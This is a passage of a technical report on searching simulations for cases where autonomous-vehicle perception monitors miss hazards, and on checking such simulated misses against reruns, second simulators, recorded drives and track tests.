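Simulated annealing starts from one test case and changes it slightly at random. If the new run scores lower, meaning closer to a miss, the search continues from there. If it scores higher, the search still accepts it with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where Δ is the increase in the score and *T* is a temperature that falls over time. For an increase of 0.1, the probability is 37% at a temperature of 0.1 and 0.7% at 0.02, so the search explores widely at first and later accepts few increases. Each step depends on the one before, so a single chain can't use several simulators at once, and it may need more runs than a slow simulator allows. Dreossi and colleagues list simulated annealing among the passive samplers, which use no feedback, while VerifAI's *Search Techniques* page lists it as active. As described here, it is active because it uses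 the score of every run.

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to all the scores so far. The model predicts a score for any untested case and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. A simple rule is to run the case with the lowest predicted score minus uncertainty. Suppose the model predicts 0.05 ± 0.05 for 280-metre skid marks at noon, and 0.3 ± 0.4 for short marks at dusk, where there are no nearby runs. These give 0 and −0.1, so the next run uses short marks at dusk.

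Fitting the model takes more computation than the other samplers need, but that hardly matters when a simulation takes minutes, so Bayesian optimisation is a natural choice for a budget of one or two hundred runs. However, it relies on nearby test cases having similar scores. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* notes that performance can drop sharply when a complex requirement breaks this assumption, and that such methods don't naturally handle discrete options, such as TaxiNet's cloud types. A yes/no alarm also breaks the assumption, because the score jumps where the monitor stops firing.

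### A cross-entropy update, and how it gets stuck

VerifAI's cross-entropy sampler splits each feature's range into equal buckets, keeps a probability for each bucket, and shifts probability towards the buckets where runs scored lowest. The example below uses a common form of the method, with invented results and weights, for skid marks between 0 and 300 metres long. After 20 runs, the sampler selects the five with the lowest scores.

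| | 0–75 m | 75–150 m | 150–225 m | 225–300 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old probability | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Runs | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Runs among the five lowest | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Share of the five lowest | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| New probability | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.225 | 0.525 |

The shares are the bucket probabilities that best fit the five lowest runs, meaning they minimise the cross-entropy. Each bucket's new probability is the average of its old probability and its share, which keeps a bucket from dropping to zero after one unlucky batch. About ten of the next 20 runs will have the longest marks.

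If every batch gives the same shares, after five updates the search picks the longest marks with a probability of 78% and the shortest with a probability of 0.8%. Suppose the shortest marks can also cause a miss, but only when the sun is low, which is the case in one of every 20 runs with those marks. There is a 77% chance that the five runs with the shortest marks in the first batch include no such miss. If the search kept sampling every length equally, it would take 80 runs on average to find one. At 0.8%, it would take about 2,560 runs, or more than five days at three minutes each, and nearly all the counterexamples in the error table would be the same miss with long marks.

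The sampler also updates each feature separately. If misses happen only with long marks at noon and short marks at dusk, it favours both lengths and both times, so up to half of its runs pair long marks with dusk or short marks with noon.

### Bandits, parallel runs and several objectives

In 2021, the VerifAI team tried to reduce both the cost of simulation and the tendency to get stuck. Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, added a sampler based on the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines while still earning money. Each bucket is a machine, and a counterexample is a win. For bucket *j*, the sampler calculates

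$$Q_j = \hat\mu_j + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{T_j}}$$

where $\hat\mu_j$ is the share of runs in the bucket that were counterexamples, $T_j$ is the number of runs in the bucket and *t* is the total number of runs. It picks the bucket with the highest *Q*. Suppose that, after 100 runs, 70 had the longest marks and 35 of those were misses, while eight had the shortest marks and none was a miss. The longest marks get 0.5 + 0.36 = 0.86 and the shortest get 0 + 1.07 = 1.07, so the sampler tries the shortest marks again.

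To compare the samplers, Viswanadha and colleagues ran seven traffic scenarios in CARLA for 30 minutes each. A run counted as a counterexample if the test car's centre came within 5 metres of another vehicle's centre. Cross-entropy found the most counterexamples, the bandit sampler found slightly fewer, and Halton sampling found the fewest. The bandit sampler's counterexamples were more varied than those from cross-entropy.

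Running five simulations in parallel gave between 2.7 and 5 times as many runs, depending on the scenario. For Halton sampling, this narrowed the confidence interval for the failure rate to between 44% and 61% of its original width. Parallel runs still benefit from a good sampler, because repeated runs of the same miss add little information.

The team also allowed a search to have several objectives, with some ranked above others. In one test, a car at an intersection had to keep 5 metres away from each of five other vehicles. With priorities among these five requirements, the search found a run that broke four of them, and with parallel simulations it found one that broke all five. Without priorities, it found a run that broke three, or four with parallel simulations. When the researchers merged the requirements into a single objective that counted only runs breaking all five, the cross-entropy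 sampler found none.

A monitor misses a hazard when a safety requirement is breached, perception is in error and the monitor raises no alarm. An engineer could treat these as three objectives, so that the search keeps runs that achieve two of them and builds on those. The engineer also wouldn't have to put metres and alarm scores on the same scale.

Priorities can also help sort the misses. In ScenicRules, Chang and colleagues give each driving rule a weight of 2 to the power of the number of rules ranked below it, and add up the weights of the rules that a run breaks. With weights of 8, 4, 1 and 1, a run that breaks the top rule and one of the bottom rules scores 9. Engineers with more misses than they can inspect could start with the highest totals.

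### What the 2026 competition says about the tools

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition for tools that test and verify systems combining software with physical processes. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the falsification category, which had eight entrants; VerifAI was not one of them. Each tool made ten attempts at each requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per attempt. The report also gives results for random sampling.

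The report names no winner because no tool had a clear advantage and not every team attempted every problem. One requirement is that a car must stay below a speed of 120 for 20 seconds under any throttle and brake inputs. Random sampling found no violation in ten attempts. CRLFal, a reinforcement learning tool, found one in every attempt, after 31 simulations on average. GLLMPro, which uses the language model GPT-5 to suggest inputs, found one in every attempt with its first simulation. On another requirement for the same car, random sampling found a violation in all ten attempts, while ARIsTEO, which first searches a fast approximation of the system, found one in only four.

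GLLMPro's prompts kept the original signal names, so the model could probably use the fact that full throttle makes a car go fast. A language model might make similarly good predictions about what causes camera errors, such as low sun or wet asphalt. Predicting that a detector will miss cones in front of an orange car would be much harder.

One of the algorithms, Part-X, also estimates how much of the input space violates the requirement. For a requirement on the gap between two cars in a line of five, it found no counterexample, and the upper limit of its 95% confidence interval was zero to the precision reported. Two other tools each found counterexamples in eight of ten attempts, and an independent check confirmed them. The failing inputs may occupy so little of the space that Part-X's estimate is nearly right, but the zero was not proof of safety.

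The benchmarks include a car's gearbox, an engine's fuel control, a pacemaker, a steam condenser and a fighter jet's ground-collision avoidance system, but none contains rendered camera images or a perception network. At the speed Wang and colleagues measured, a single attempt of 1,500 simulations would take about three days. The results are therefore a weak guide to which tool would find a perception monitor's misses in 200 runs, so engineers should include random or Halton sampling as a baseline in their own tests.

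### Adaptive stress testing and reinforcement learning

The samplers above fix each test case before the run starts. Some misses depend on timing, such as when a car brakes just as glare hits the camera. Adaptive stress testing, which researchers first used on aircraft collision avoidance systems, lets the search intervene at every time step. An algorithm such as reinforcement learning chooses small disturbances, for example in a pedestrian's walking speed or the sensor noise. It gets a large reward for causing a failure and a penalty for each unlikely disturbance, so it searches for the most likely failure.

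The penalty is usually the negative logarithm of the probability. For normally distributed noise, an error of *z* standard deviations adds *z*²/2 to the penalty, ignoring a constant. One error of four standard deviations adds 8, while eight errors of one standard deviation add only 4 in total. If both cause a crash, the series of small errors ranks higher in the search. This helps find misses, because a monitor that checks consistency over time has difficulty detecting small, steady errors.

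To find missed hazards, the search needs a reward that depends on the alarm as well as the crash. If every crash earns the same reward, the search can maximize its reward with crashes that the monitor predicted. The likelihoods also have to reflect how long real errors last, or the search will avoid long errors as too unlikely.

Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, compared reinforcement learning with cross-entropy sampling, using Scenic and VerifAI. A simulated car tried to make the vehicles behind it crash into each other while staying safe itself. In 1,000 samples on a multi-lane road, reinforcement learning found 155 counterexamples on average and cross-entropy found 118. But with a line of cars in a single lane, cross-entropy found 528 and reinforcement learning found 104.

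Counting counterexamples per sample favours reinforcement learning, because its simulations took longer. On the multi-lane road, each took 7.2 seconds, compared with 2.2 for cross-entropy, so cross-entropy found about two and a half times as many counterexamples per second. Reinforcement learning covered the space of failures better in the single lane, but the two measures of coverage gave conflicting results on the multi-lane road. The vehicles under attack followed simple rules for keeping their distance and changing lanes, so the study doesn't show how well the method finds perception failures. A thousand simulations of a full driving system would take about two days.

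### Building on earlier runs

A search can also save time by reusing parts of earlier simulation runs. Elimelech and colleagues treat falsification as a motion planning problem, like finding a path for a robot arm. Each point on the path is a complete scene and the run it produced, and each step changes the scene slightly. The algorithm grows a tree of these scenes until one ends in failure. When a step moves an obstacle, the algorithm rewinds the run to the moment the car's sensor would first detect the change and simulates only the rest.

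They tested this on a simulated car that had learned to steer around obstacles using lidar. The table gives the effort before the first crash on the hardest of three tracks, averaged over 20 attempts.

| Method | Scenes tested | Control steps simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 240 | 21,726 |
| Genetic algorithm | 211 | 19,357 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 156 | 14,411 |
| Motion planning (simplified version) | 110 | 7,518 |

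The advantage was smaller when failures were easy to find. On the easiest track, random sampling needed 84 scenes, Bayesian optimisation 59 and motion planning 57, while the genetic algorithm did worse than random sampling. Elimelech and colleagues don't expect their method to be best in every case. Their simulator was also lightweight and far from photorealistic.

For a perception monitor, how much of a run the simulator can reuse depends on which feature changes. Skid marks 200 metres ahead don't affect the early camera images, so the simulator can reuse that part of the run. A new time of day changes every image, so the simulator has to start the run again. When it rewinds, the simulator must also restore the memory of any monitor that uses past frames.

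*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) presents Foresee, a tool that looks for near misses in runs that ended safely. It uses road users' positions and speeds to find moments when a small change could have caused a collision. It then cuts out the 6 or 10 seconds around each moment and runs four variants, in which the closest road user steers differently or is a different type of vehicle.

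The researchers tested two camera-and-lidar driving systems, InterFuser and Transfuser, on CARLA routes that both the system and the simulator had completed without a crash. With 10-second clips and up to four moments per run, Foresee found an average of 94 collisions for InterFuser, compared with 33 when the moments were chosen at random and 65 when they were chosen by SelfOracle, a monitor that detects unusual images. For Transfuser, the differences were small, with 28 collisions for Foresee, 21 for random choice and 23 for SelfOracle. Trying every second of each InterFuser run found 233 collisions, but only 3.5 per hour, compared with 14.6 per hour for Foresee.

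In the comparison with SelfOracle, the moments with the most unusual images were not the best places to look for crashes, so some crashes probably began in scenes that looked normal to SelfOracle. An engineer could run SelfOracle in shadow mode during Foresee's variants and keep the crashes with no alarm. Many of these would have causes other than perception, so they would need a replay with the true positions to check the cause. In Apollo, for instance, Foresee exposed crashes in which the car swerved around a vehicle, began to wobble and left its lane. Because the clips are short, a monitor that needs several seconds of history should start earlier.

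### Searching for failures of perception alone

Most crashes that a general search finds are not useful for testing a perception monitor. Wang and colleagues ran two existing search tools for six hours each on Pylot, an open-source driving system. One found 98 collisions, nine of them caused by perception alone, and the other found 265, six of them caused by perception alone. In most of the others, a different module was at fault or several modules failed together.

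MoDitector targets one module at a time and compares its output with what it should have produced from its input. Each scenario's score rises with the target module's error, and falls with the average error of the other modules and with the distance to a collision. MoDitector makes small changes to scenarios with high scores and large changes to those with low scores. Its developers tested it on four scenarios for three hours each, and it found an average of 55.3 collisions due to perception alone. The best of the other tools found 18.3, and random search found 7.7. When the developers replaced the detector's output with the true object positions and reran the scenarios MoDitector had found, 89% of the collisions disappeared.

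MoDitector would need two changes to test monitors. It checks for module errors only in the half-second before a collision, when an alarm would usually come too late. Its measure of perception error also averages over only the objects the detector has found, so missing a pedestrian entirely doesn't increase the measured error. A search for misses should use the simulator's full list of objects and check for errors from at least as early as the start of the alarm window.

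Compositional falsification saves simulation time by testing perception on its own. Engineers begin with two sets of fast simulations without rendering. In one, the controller receives the true position, and in the other it receives the worst estimate they consider possible. If a test case is safe in both sets, perception errors can't cause a breach there. If it fails in both, the controller is at fault. Perception matters in the cases that fail only with the worst estimate.

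In those cases, the engineers render single images and run the perception network and the monitor on them, without simulating any movement. They then run full closed-loop simulations only for cases with a large perception error and no alarm. For TaxiNet, rendering one image for each of the 15,625 combinations of the six original features would take about two hours at half a second per image, compared with 130 hours for full runs. If 200 cases had a large error and no alarm, the full runs for those would take less than two more hours.

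Many of the suspicious cases will turn out to be harmless, and the closed-loop runs filter them out. Wang and colleagues took 100 safe runs and randomly shifted or resized the boxes around detected objects. Distortions of up to 10% caused failures in 3% of the runs, up to 20% in 6%, and up to 50% in 19%.

Overlooked cases are harder to deal with because they stay on the list of apparently safe conditions. A 30-centimetre error may not look suspicious in one image, but it can push an aircraft off the centreline if it lasts for 20 seconds. The aircraft may also drift to positions and angles that the images didn't cover. The threshold for a suspicious error should therefore be low, and some full simulation runs should test conditions that looked safe. A monitor that checks consistency over time needs to be tested on short image sequences rather than single images.

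### How a search can mislead

Repeats of the same run can differ, which can mislead a search. To reduce these differences, Wang and colleagues used a CARLA mode that advances the simulator and the driving software in step. They repeated each experiment three times, as did Naziri and Stocco. Repetition matters especially for an active search, which keeps returning to borderline cases. If an aircraft normally drifts 2.3 metres from the centreline, with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres between runs, it will exceed a limit of 2.5 metres in about 2.3% of runs, or four or five times in 200. The sampler will then shift towards conditions that were no worse than others.

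Engineers should rerun each miss perhaps ten times, with different seeds for the traffic and the noise, and record how often it recurs. A miss that happens once in ten runs may still be dangerous, but it is weaker evidence than one that happens every time. They should also save all the inputs to full precision. In the ARCH competition, one team's inputs failed the validity check because exporting them had rounded a throttle angle just below 61.2 degrees to exactly 61.2, which the rules didn't allow.

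Simulator bugs can look exactly like missed hazards. Naziri and Stocco found that CARLA can place some of a map's sensors on the road as invisible objects, and that a vehicle placed on top of one registers a collision. They avoided this by dropping the vehicles onto the road from 2 metres up. If a moving car hits an invisible object, the simulator lists an obstacle that the detector didn't report and the monitor raised no alarm for. The run gets a strongly negative score, which steers the search toward similar runs. Watching a recording of one run from each group of similar misses catches most such bugs.

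The scoring code can have faults too. FalCAuN, one of the ARCH tools, checks signals only at certain moments, and the organisers' validation didn't confirm some of its counterexamples because of how the signals behaved between those moments. The same problem would arise if a monitor's score briefly passed the threshold between two recorded steps, so the trace should record the score every time the monitor runs.

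A search can also use up its simulations on failures that the monitor already flags. This is likely if engineers search for breaches and check the alarms afterwards, as they must when they can't see inside a yes/no monitor. Suppose 40% of TaxiNet's runs in heavy rain lead to a breach and the monitor always raises an alarm in time, while 10% of runs with skid marks in dry weather lead to a breach without an alarm. A cross-entropy sampler that scores runs only on whether they lead to a breach will sample more runs in heavy rain, where the monitor misses no breaches.

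The simplest remedy is to treat every run with a timely alarm as a pass when updating the sampler. Engineers can do better if the monitor uses only the time and the weather. They know before a run starts whether the monitor will raise an alarm, so they can use the whole simulation budget on conditions in which it won't.

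## Checking simulated misses against the real world

A search produces a table of misses by a simulated vehicle, and engineers have to find out which of them would also happen on a real vehicle. Some would never happen on a real road, and repairing the monitor for them wastes time. The simulator can also fail to reproduce misses that do happen on real roads, which is worse and harder to detect because those misses are not in the table.

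Engineers can check existing entries in five ways, from cheapest to most expensive: rerun the miss, review whether its conditions are plausible, run it in a second simulator, search recorded drives for similar scenes, and stage it on a test track. A miss is real only if the perception error, the lack of a timely alarm and the breach of the safety requirement all recur. Recorded drives can confirm only the error and the missing alarm, because a different driver or system was controlling the recorded car.

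### Reruns and a plausibility review

Reruns of each miss should vary the random seed and also shift the conditions slightly, by half a metre or half a second, because nobody can set up a real road exactly like a simulated one. If a miss disappears when the pedestrian starts half a second later, it is probably rare, and a track crew is unlikely to reproduce it.

Next, an engineer compares the conditions of the simulated miss with those that occur in the operational design domain. Adjusting an implausible miss is usually better than discarding it. For example, a search might find a TaxiNet miss with almost black skid marks 280 metres long, while photographs of the runway show only grey ones up to 120 metres long. The engineer can shorten and lighten the marks to match the photographs and run the case again. If the miss persists, the original was an extreme version of something that can happen.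 At this stage, the engineer also replays the run on the simulator's true values to rule out controller faults.

### Running the miss in a second simulator

Two simulators can disagree about the same test more than one might expect. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues tested PeVi, which uses a camera and other sensor data to warn drivers about pedestrians. They built nearly the same bare scene, a straight road with one pedestrian crossing from the right, in the commercial simulators PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. A genetic algorithm varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, position and direction.

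The search produced 400 collisions or near misses in each simulator. The researchers counted a collision or near miss as a safety violation if PeVi had also failed to detect the pedestrian. Such a violation is similar to a hazard missed by a perception monitor, although PeVi detects pedestrians itself rather than checking another perception system. The researchers then ran each simulator's scenarios in the other.

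| Violations found in | Number | Also a violation in the other simulator | Dangerous there, but PeVi detected the pedestrian | No longer dangerous there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 (34%) | 45 | 106 |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (90%) | 0 | 24 |

If engineers had searched in PreScan and kept only what Pro-SiVIC confirmed, they would have discarded two thirds of the violations. Neither simulator is ground truth, so the disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. Many of the PreScan violations disappeared in Pro-SiVIC because the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other, which is not evidence about perception. In such cases, it makes sense to adjust the pedestrian's timing until the two come close again before checking for the detection and the alarm.

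Speed was the only cause of violations that held in both simulators. Above 72 km/h, every dangerous scenario was a violation. A pattern shared by two simulators is probably a better guide to repairs than any single scenario.

Setting up the second simulator took considerable work during a two-month research visit, but engineers only have to do this once. Borg and colleagues also found that PeVi lost about a fifth of the messages from Pro-SiVIC, so they ran each scenario in Pro-SiVIC 20 times and used the most frequent result.

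*Two is Better Than One* (2023) proposes combining general-purpose simulators to make test results more reliable, mainly for companies that can't get a detailed model of the specific vehicle. The study compared the combination with a digital twin of a small electric car. The digital twin is also a simulation, so agreement with it is weaker evidence than agreement with a real car.

A second simulator helps less with monitors that read camera images, because its images may differ from real ones as much as the first simulator's do. Recorded drives and track tests avoid this problem because they use real sensor data.

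### Searching recorded drives with a Scenic program

Car makers and researchers have recorded and labelled large numbers of real drives. If one of them contains a scene like the simulated miss, engineers can run the real perception network and the unchanged monitor on it. Finding such a scene is difficult. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm for this search. It checks whether a Scenic program, normally used to generate scenes, could have generated a given labelled scene.

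Take a program for a pedestrian 10 to 25 metres ahead of the car, at most 2 metres to either side, and outside an intersection:

```
ego = new Car on road
walker = new Pedestrian offset by Range(-2, 2) @ Range(10, 25)
require not (walker in intersection)
```

The labels give the type, position and heading of each object, and a map gives the roads and intersections. The algorithm works as follows:

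1. It picks which labelled object plays which role, for example pedestrian number 7 as `walker`.
2. It sorts the features so that each comes after those it depends on. The ego car's position comes first, because the pedestrian's position depends on it.
3. It translates the first feature into a formula and passes it to a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. Here the question is whether the car's labelled position is on the road.
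4. If it is, the algorithm fixes that value and moves on. A label with the pedestrian 1 metre to the right and 18 metres ahead passes, because the two `Range` values could be 1 and 18.
5. When all the features have passed, it checks the `require` lines. If anything fails, it tries another assignment of roles, skipping those that begin with a combination that has already failed.

Kim and colleagues first considered using one formula for the whole program, but it became too large to solve beyond toy examples. Checking one feature at a time keeps the formulas small. The solver still has to check features together when they share a hidden random value, as when two cars are placed relative to the same random point on the kerb.

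The researchers tested the algorithm with five scenarios on 700 street images from nuScenes, a public collection of labelled drives. Three people searched the same images by hand. The algorithm found every image that all three agreed on, and some that they missed. For a pedestrian in an intersection, the algorithm returned 58 images and the people found 42. Of the 16 extra images, eight were real matches and eight were returned because of labelling errors, such as a pedestrian on the pavement who was labelled as being in the intersection. For a car cutting in from the right, neither the people nor the algorithm found any match.

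The algorithm took 7 to 40 minutes per scenario, while a person took about an hour for all five, so on 700 images it reduced human effort more than time. Its running time grows exponentially with the number of objects because it may have to try every way of assigning roles to them.

*Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to behaviour over time, as needed for monitors that check consistency. The algorithm turns each object's behaviour into a state machine. At each time step, it keeps only the states that could produce the labelled behaviour. If an object has no states left, that stretch of the recording doesn't match the program. For example, a program may have a car follow its lane and change lanes at a random distance between 1 and 15 metres from a stopped car. It would match a recording with a lane change at 10 metres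 but not one at 20 metres.

This version was right 80% of the time on 20 short clips, compared with 60% for GPT-4o and 45% for Claude 3.5, two models from 2024 that were given the video. The algorithm had an advantage because it worked from labels, while the models had only the images and also had to identify the objects involved. The algorithm's mistakes came from the labels for road users' behaviour, which a network had predicted. The network labelled one car as switching from a left turn to a right turn when the car was only turning left. A search with eight objects exceeded its 10-second limit.

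To check a simulated miss, the engineer narrows the original Scenic program to conditions close to the miss and searches real recordings for matches. If the network makes the same error on the matching recordings and the monitor raises no alarm, the miss is probably real. If the network detects everything correctly in several close matches, the simulated images probably caused the error. The network and the monitor should not have learned from these recordings, because both may do better on them than on new scenes.

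The method compares only features that appear in both the program and the labels. A program for a pedestrian at dusk will return pedestrians at every hour if the labels don't include the time. The nuScenes labels in the 2021 study had only type, position and heading, so they couldn't be used to find skid marks or wet asphalt. An engineer would have to label those features first or check the matches by hand. A simulated miss with no matches may still be realistic, and the lack of matches suggests what to record next.

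### The 2020 track study

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) provides the most direct evidence on whether simulated failures recur on a real car. The team used lidar and cameras to scan part of GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California, and built a virtual copy of it for the LGSVL driving simulator. The car was a Lincoln MKZ with a lidar and three cameras, running Apollo 3.5.

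In the test scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates on the road and walks on. The Scenic program fixed the starting positions and varied three numbers: the delay before the pedestrian sets off (7 to 15 seconds), the distance walked before hesitating (4 to 7 metres) and the length of the hesitation (1 to 3 seconds). The car's centre was required to stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian's centre at all times. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre, so this leaves only about 0.4 metres between the bumper and the centre of a pedestrian directly ahead.

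VerifAI generated 1,294 simulated cases, and about 2% broke the requirement. The researchers plotted the robustness against the three parameters, looked for clusters and picked seven cases to run on the track. Two were unsafe in simulation, three were safe but close to unsafe ones, and two were clearly safe. The researchers chose cases near the middle of the clusters, hoping that small errors in staging would not change the result. On the track, a pulley moved a pedestrian dummy across the road, and the crew ran each case between two and five times.

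| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

When cases that were unsafe in simulation were run on the track, 62.5% of the runs were also unsafe, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. For cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3% of the track runs were also safe.

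If the eight unsafe-case runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for that share would be about 24% to 91%. The real uncertainty is larger because these eight runs repeat only two cases. All the runs also used the same intersection and the same dummy.

Repeated runs of the same case varied a lot. In one case, the smallest distance between car and dummy ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs. In the only unsafe run of a case that was safe in simulation, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in the simulator. Staging error caused part of these differences, because a person had to start the pulley system by hand when a countdown ended.

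To separate staging errors from simulator errors, the researchers took several track runs, worked out the values that actually occurred, and simulated each run five times with them. They measured the difference between two of the car's paths as the largest gap at any point, in metres or seconds. The real and simulated paths differed by between 5 and 11, while repeated simulations differed from each other by between 1 and 4. Better staging would therefore not have removed the difference between track and simulation. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator modelled the uphill road imprecisely. The simulator, LGSVL, always gives the same result for the same input, so the differences between repeated simulations came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

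The study tested a whole vehicle that had no perception monitor. Fremont and colleagues attributed four of the six unsafe track runs to planning. In those four, Apollo kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking. They attributed one run to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path and one to perception. In the perception case, which ended in the collision, Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. Whether a monitor's miss recurs also depends on how the monitor reacts to real sensor data, so the 62.5% is a poor estimate of how many simulated monitor misses are real. No published track study appears to have measured that share.

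Track tests are expensive. Eight people spent half a day setting up the scenario and another half day on about 25 runs.

### Small cars and mixed reality

Small model cars allow many more physical tests. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, compared a 1:16 scale car on an indoor track with a virtual copy of both. Three steering networks had to keep the car in its lane while the researchers corrupted the camera images with effects such as noise, blur and fog. Failures were equally severe in both settings in 58% of the 285 comparisons, worse on the physical car in 27% and worse in simulation in 15%.

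For adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to the image calculated to mislead a network, the difference was reversed. Results were worse in simulation in 16 of 36 comparisons and worse on the physical car in none. A simulated miss that depends on specially chosen pixels is therefore more suspect than one caused by blur. However, the researchers trained separate networks on simulated and real images, so some of the differences may come from the networks rather than the simulator.

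*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) added two settings between simulation and reality. In the first, a physical model car drives on a real track, but the simulator supplies its sensor data. In the second, called mixed reality, the car uses its real sensors, and software adds virtual obstacles to the data. The researchers tested a network that steers directly from camera images and a system that detects obstacles by lidar and then plans a path. The table gives the failed runs for three of the tests.

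| Test | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Mixed reality | Fully real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, obstacles on and after a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar system, same track | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In simulation, the same camera network failed on a track that it could drive in the real world and passed in a room where it really failed. When the researchers gave the lidar system the true obstacle positions, it passed all eight real runs, so its real failures were due to perception errors that the simulation had not reproduced.

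These were short indoor tests with a simple simulator, and Lambertenghi and colleagues expect the same problems, to different degrees, with full-size cars and better simulators. They also point out that researchers have tested many monitors only in simulators. They suggest mixed reality, which would let engineers put a virtual pedestrian in front of a real car without a dummy and a pulley. If the monitor flags unfamiliar images, engineers would first have to check that the virtual pedestrian doesn't trigger an alarm just because it looks artificial.

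Real tests can run slower than the simulations they check. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) uses simulation to find conditions in which a real vehicle can try manoeuvres such as J-turns at low risk, then compares the two under matched conditions. The real vehicle reached only 5.6 metres a second, against 12.8 in the simulator. Geometric measurements carried over directly, but rates such as how fast the car turned carried over only after an adjustment for speed. The study is about vehicle motion, but slow track tests pose a similar problem for monitors. At half the speed, the car takes twice as long to reach a pedestrian, so an alarm that would come too late on the road may come in time on the track.

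There is little evidence on whether simulated and real tests lead to the same verdict. Only eight of the 235 studies in the 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues report how often a vehicle passed or failed, or how often a human had to take over.

### Forty hypothetical misses

The table tracks a batch of 40 simulated misses through the five checks. All the numbers are hypothetical, and computing times assume three minutes per run.

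| Check | Misses going in | Result | Misses going on | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten reruns each | 40 | 6 recur at most once and go on a list of rare failures | 34 | 20 hours of computing |
| Plausibility review | 34 | 4 are simulator bugs, 6 need conditions that don't occur | 24 | One day for one engineer |
| Second simulator | 24 | 13 recur, 11 don't | 24, with the 13 first | 12 hours of computing, if it is already set up |
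| Recorded drives | 24 | 10 have matching scenes, of which 6 show the same miss and 4 don't | 14 without a match | A few days for one engineer |
| Test track | 14, in 5 groups of similar misses | Of 5 staged cases, 3 recur, representing 9 misses | None | Three days for eight people |

Engineers end up with 15 misses to act on, six from recorded drives and nine from the track. Another nine look like products of the simulator. For the six from recorded drives, engineers know that the network made the error and the monitor raised no alarm, but they have seen the breach only in simulation.

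The second simulator does not remove any misses in this example. Because the results of comparing PreScan and Pro-SiVIC depended heavily on the direction of the comparison, a miss's failure to recur in the second simulator justifies testing it later, but not dropping it. A team without a second simulator can go straight to the recorded drives.

Without the quick checks, staging all 40 misses four times each would take about 23 days instead of three, at half a day of set-up per case and 25 runs per half day. Because each case gets only a few runs, the crew should record the perception output and the alarms as well as the distance to the dummy. If the car stops in time because the dummy started late, they can still see whether the network lost the dummy and whether the monitor raised an alarm.

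### Misses that the simulator never shows

All 40 misses in the example came from the simulator, so none of these checks would have found a real-world miss that doesn't appear in simulation. Reruns and plausibility reviews can't find such misses, but the other three checks can if engineers also use them on cases that looked safe in simulation.

A check in a second simulator should include a sample of the cases that were safe in the first, as well as the misses. Borg and colleagues had 171 dangerous scenarios in which PeVi detected the pedestrian in PreScan. In Pro-SiVIC, PeVi missed the pedestrian in 38 of them. Rerunning only the PreScan violations would not have revealed these misses.

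With recorded drives, engineers can skip the query, run the network and the monitor on every labelled recording they have, and list the perception errors that cause no alarm. They then rebuild those scenes in the simulator. If an error doesn't appear there, the simulator lacks whatever caused it, and searching it can't find other misses with the same cause. Some developers whom Song and colleagues interviewed noted that simplified simulations can leave out objects or effects that turn out to matter in real operation. Recordings cover far more scenes than a test track can, but they contain few dangerous ones.

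The crew can run some cases that look safe in simulation on the track alongside the misses, as the 2020 study did, but they may not find a hidden miss this way. If 2% of the cases that look safe are really misses, 20 runs of such cases have only a 33% chance of including one.

Simulation may help identify which tests to repeat in the real world. In the model-car study, the physical car failed 25 of the 86 tests that the simulated car had passed. Stocco and colleagues measured how uncertain the steering network had been in simulation by switching off random parts of it and seeing how much its outputs varied. Running only the 42 tests with above-median uncertainty on the physical car would have found 21 of the 25 failures.

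This shortcut can work poorly for a monitor that also relies on the network's uncertainty. Such a monitor is likely to raise an alarm in the cases the shortcut selects, and it misses the errors the network makes with confidence, like the four failures the shortcut skipped. Engineers testing such a monitor should choose some of their track cases at random.

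## Diagnosing misses and retraining the monitor

After engineers confirm a miss, they need to find out why the monitor failed, because the repair depends on the cause. Lowering the alarm threshold helps if the monitor's score rose before the breach but stayed just under the threshold. It doesn't help if a skid mark caused the breach and the monitor uses only a clock and a rain sensor, because neither can detect the mark.

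### Finding the cause

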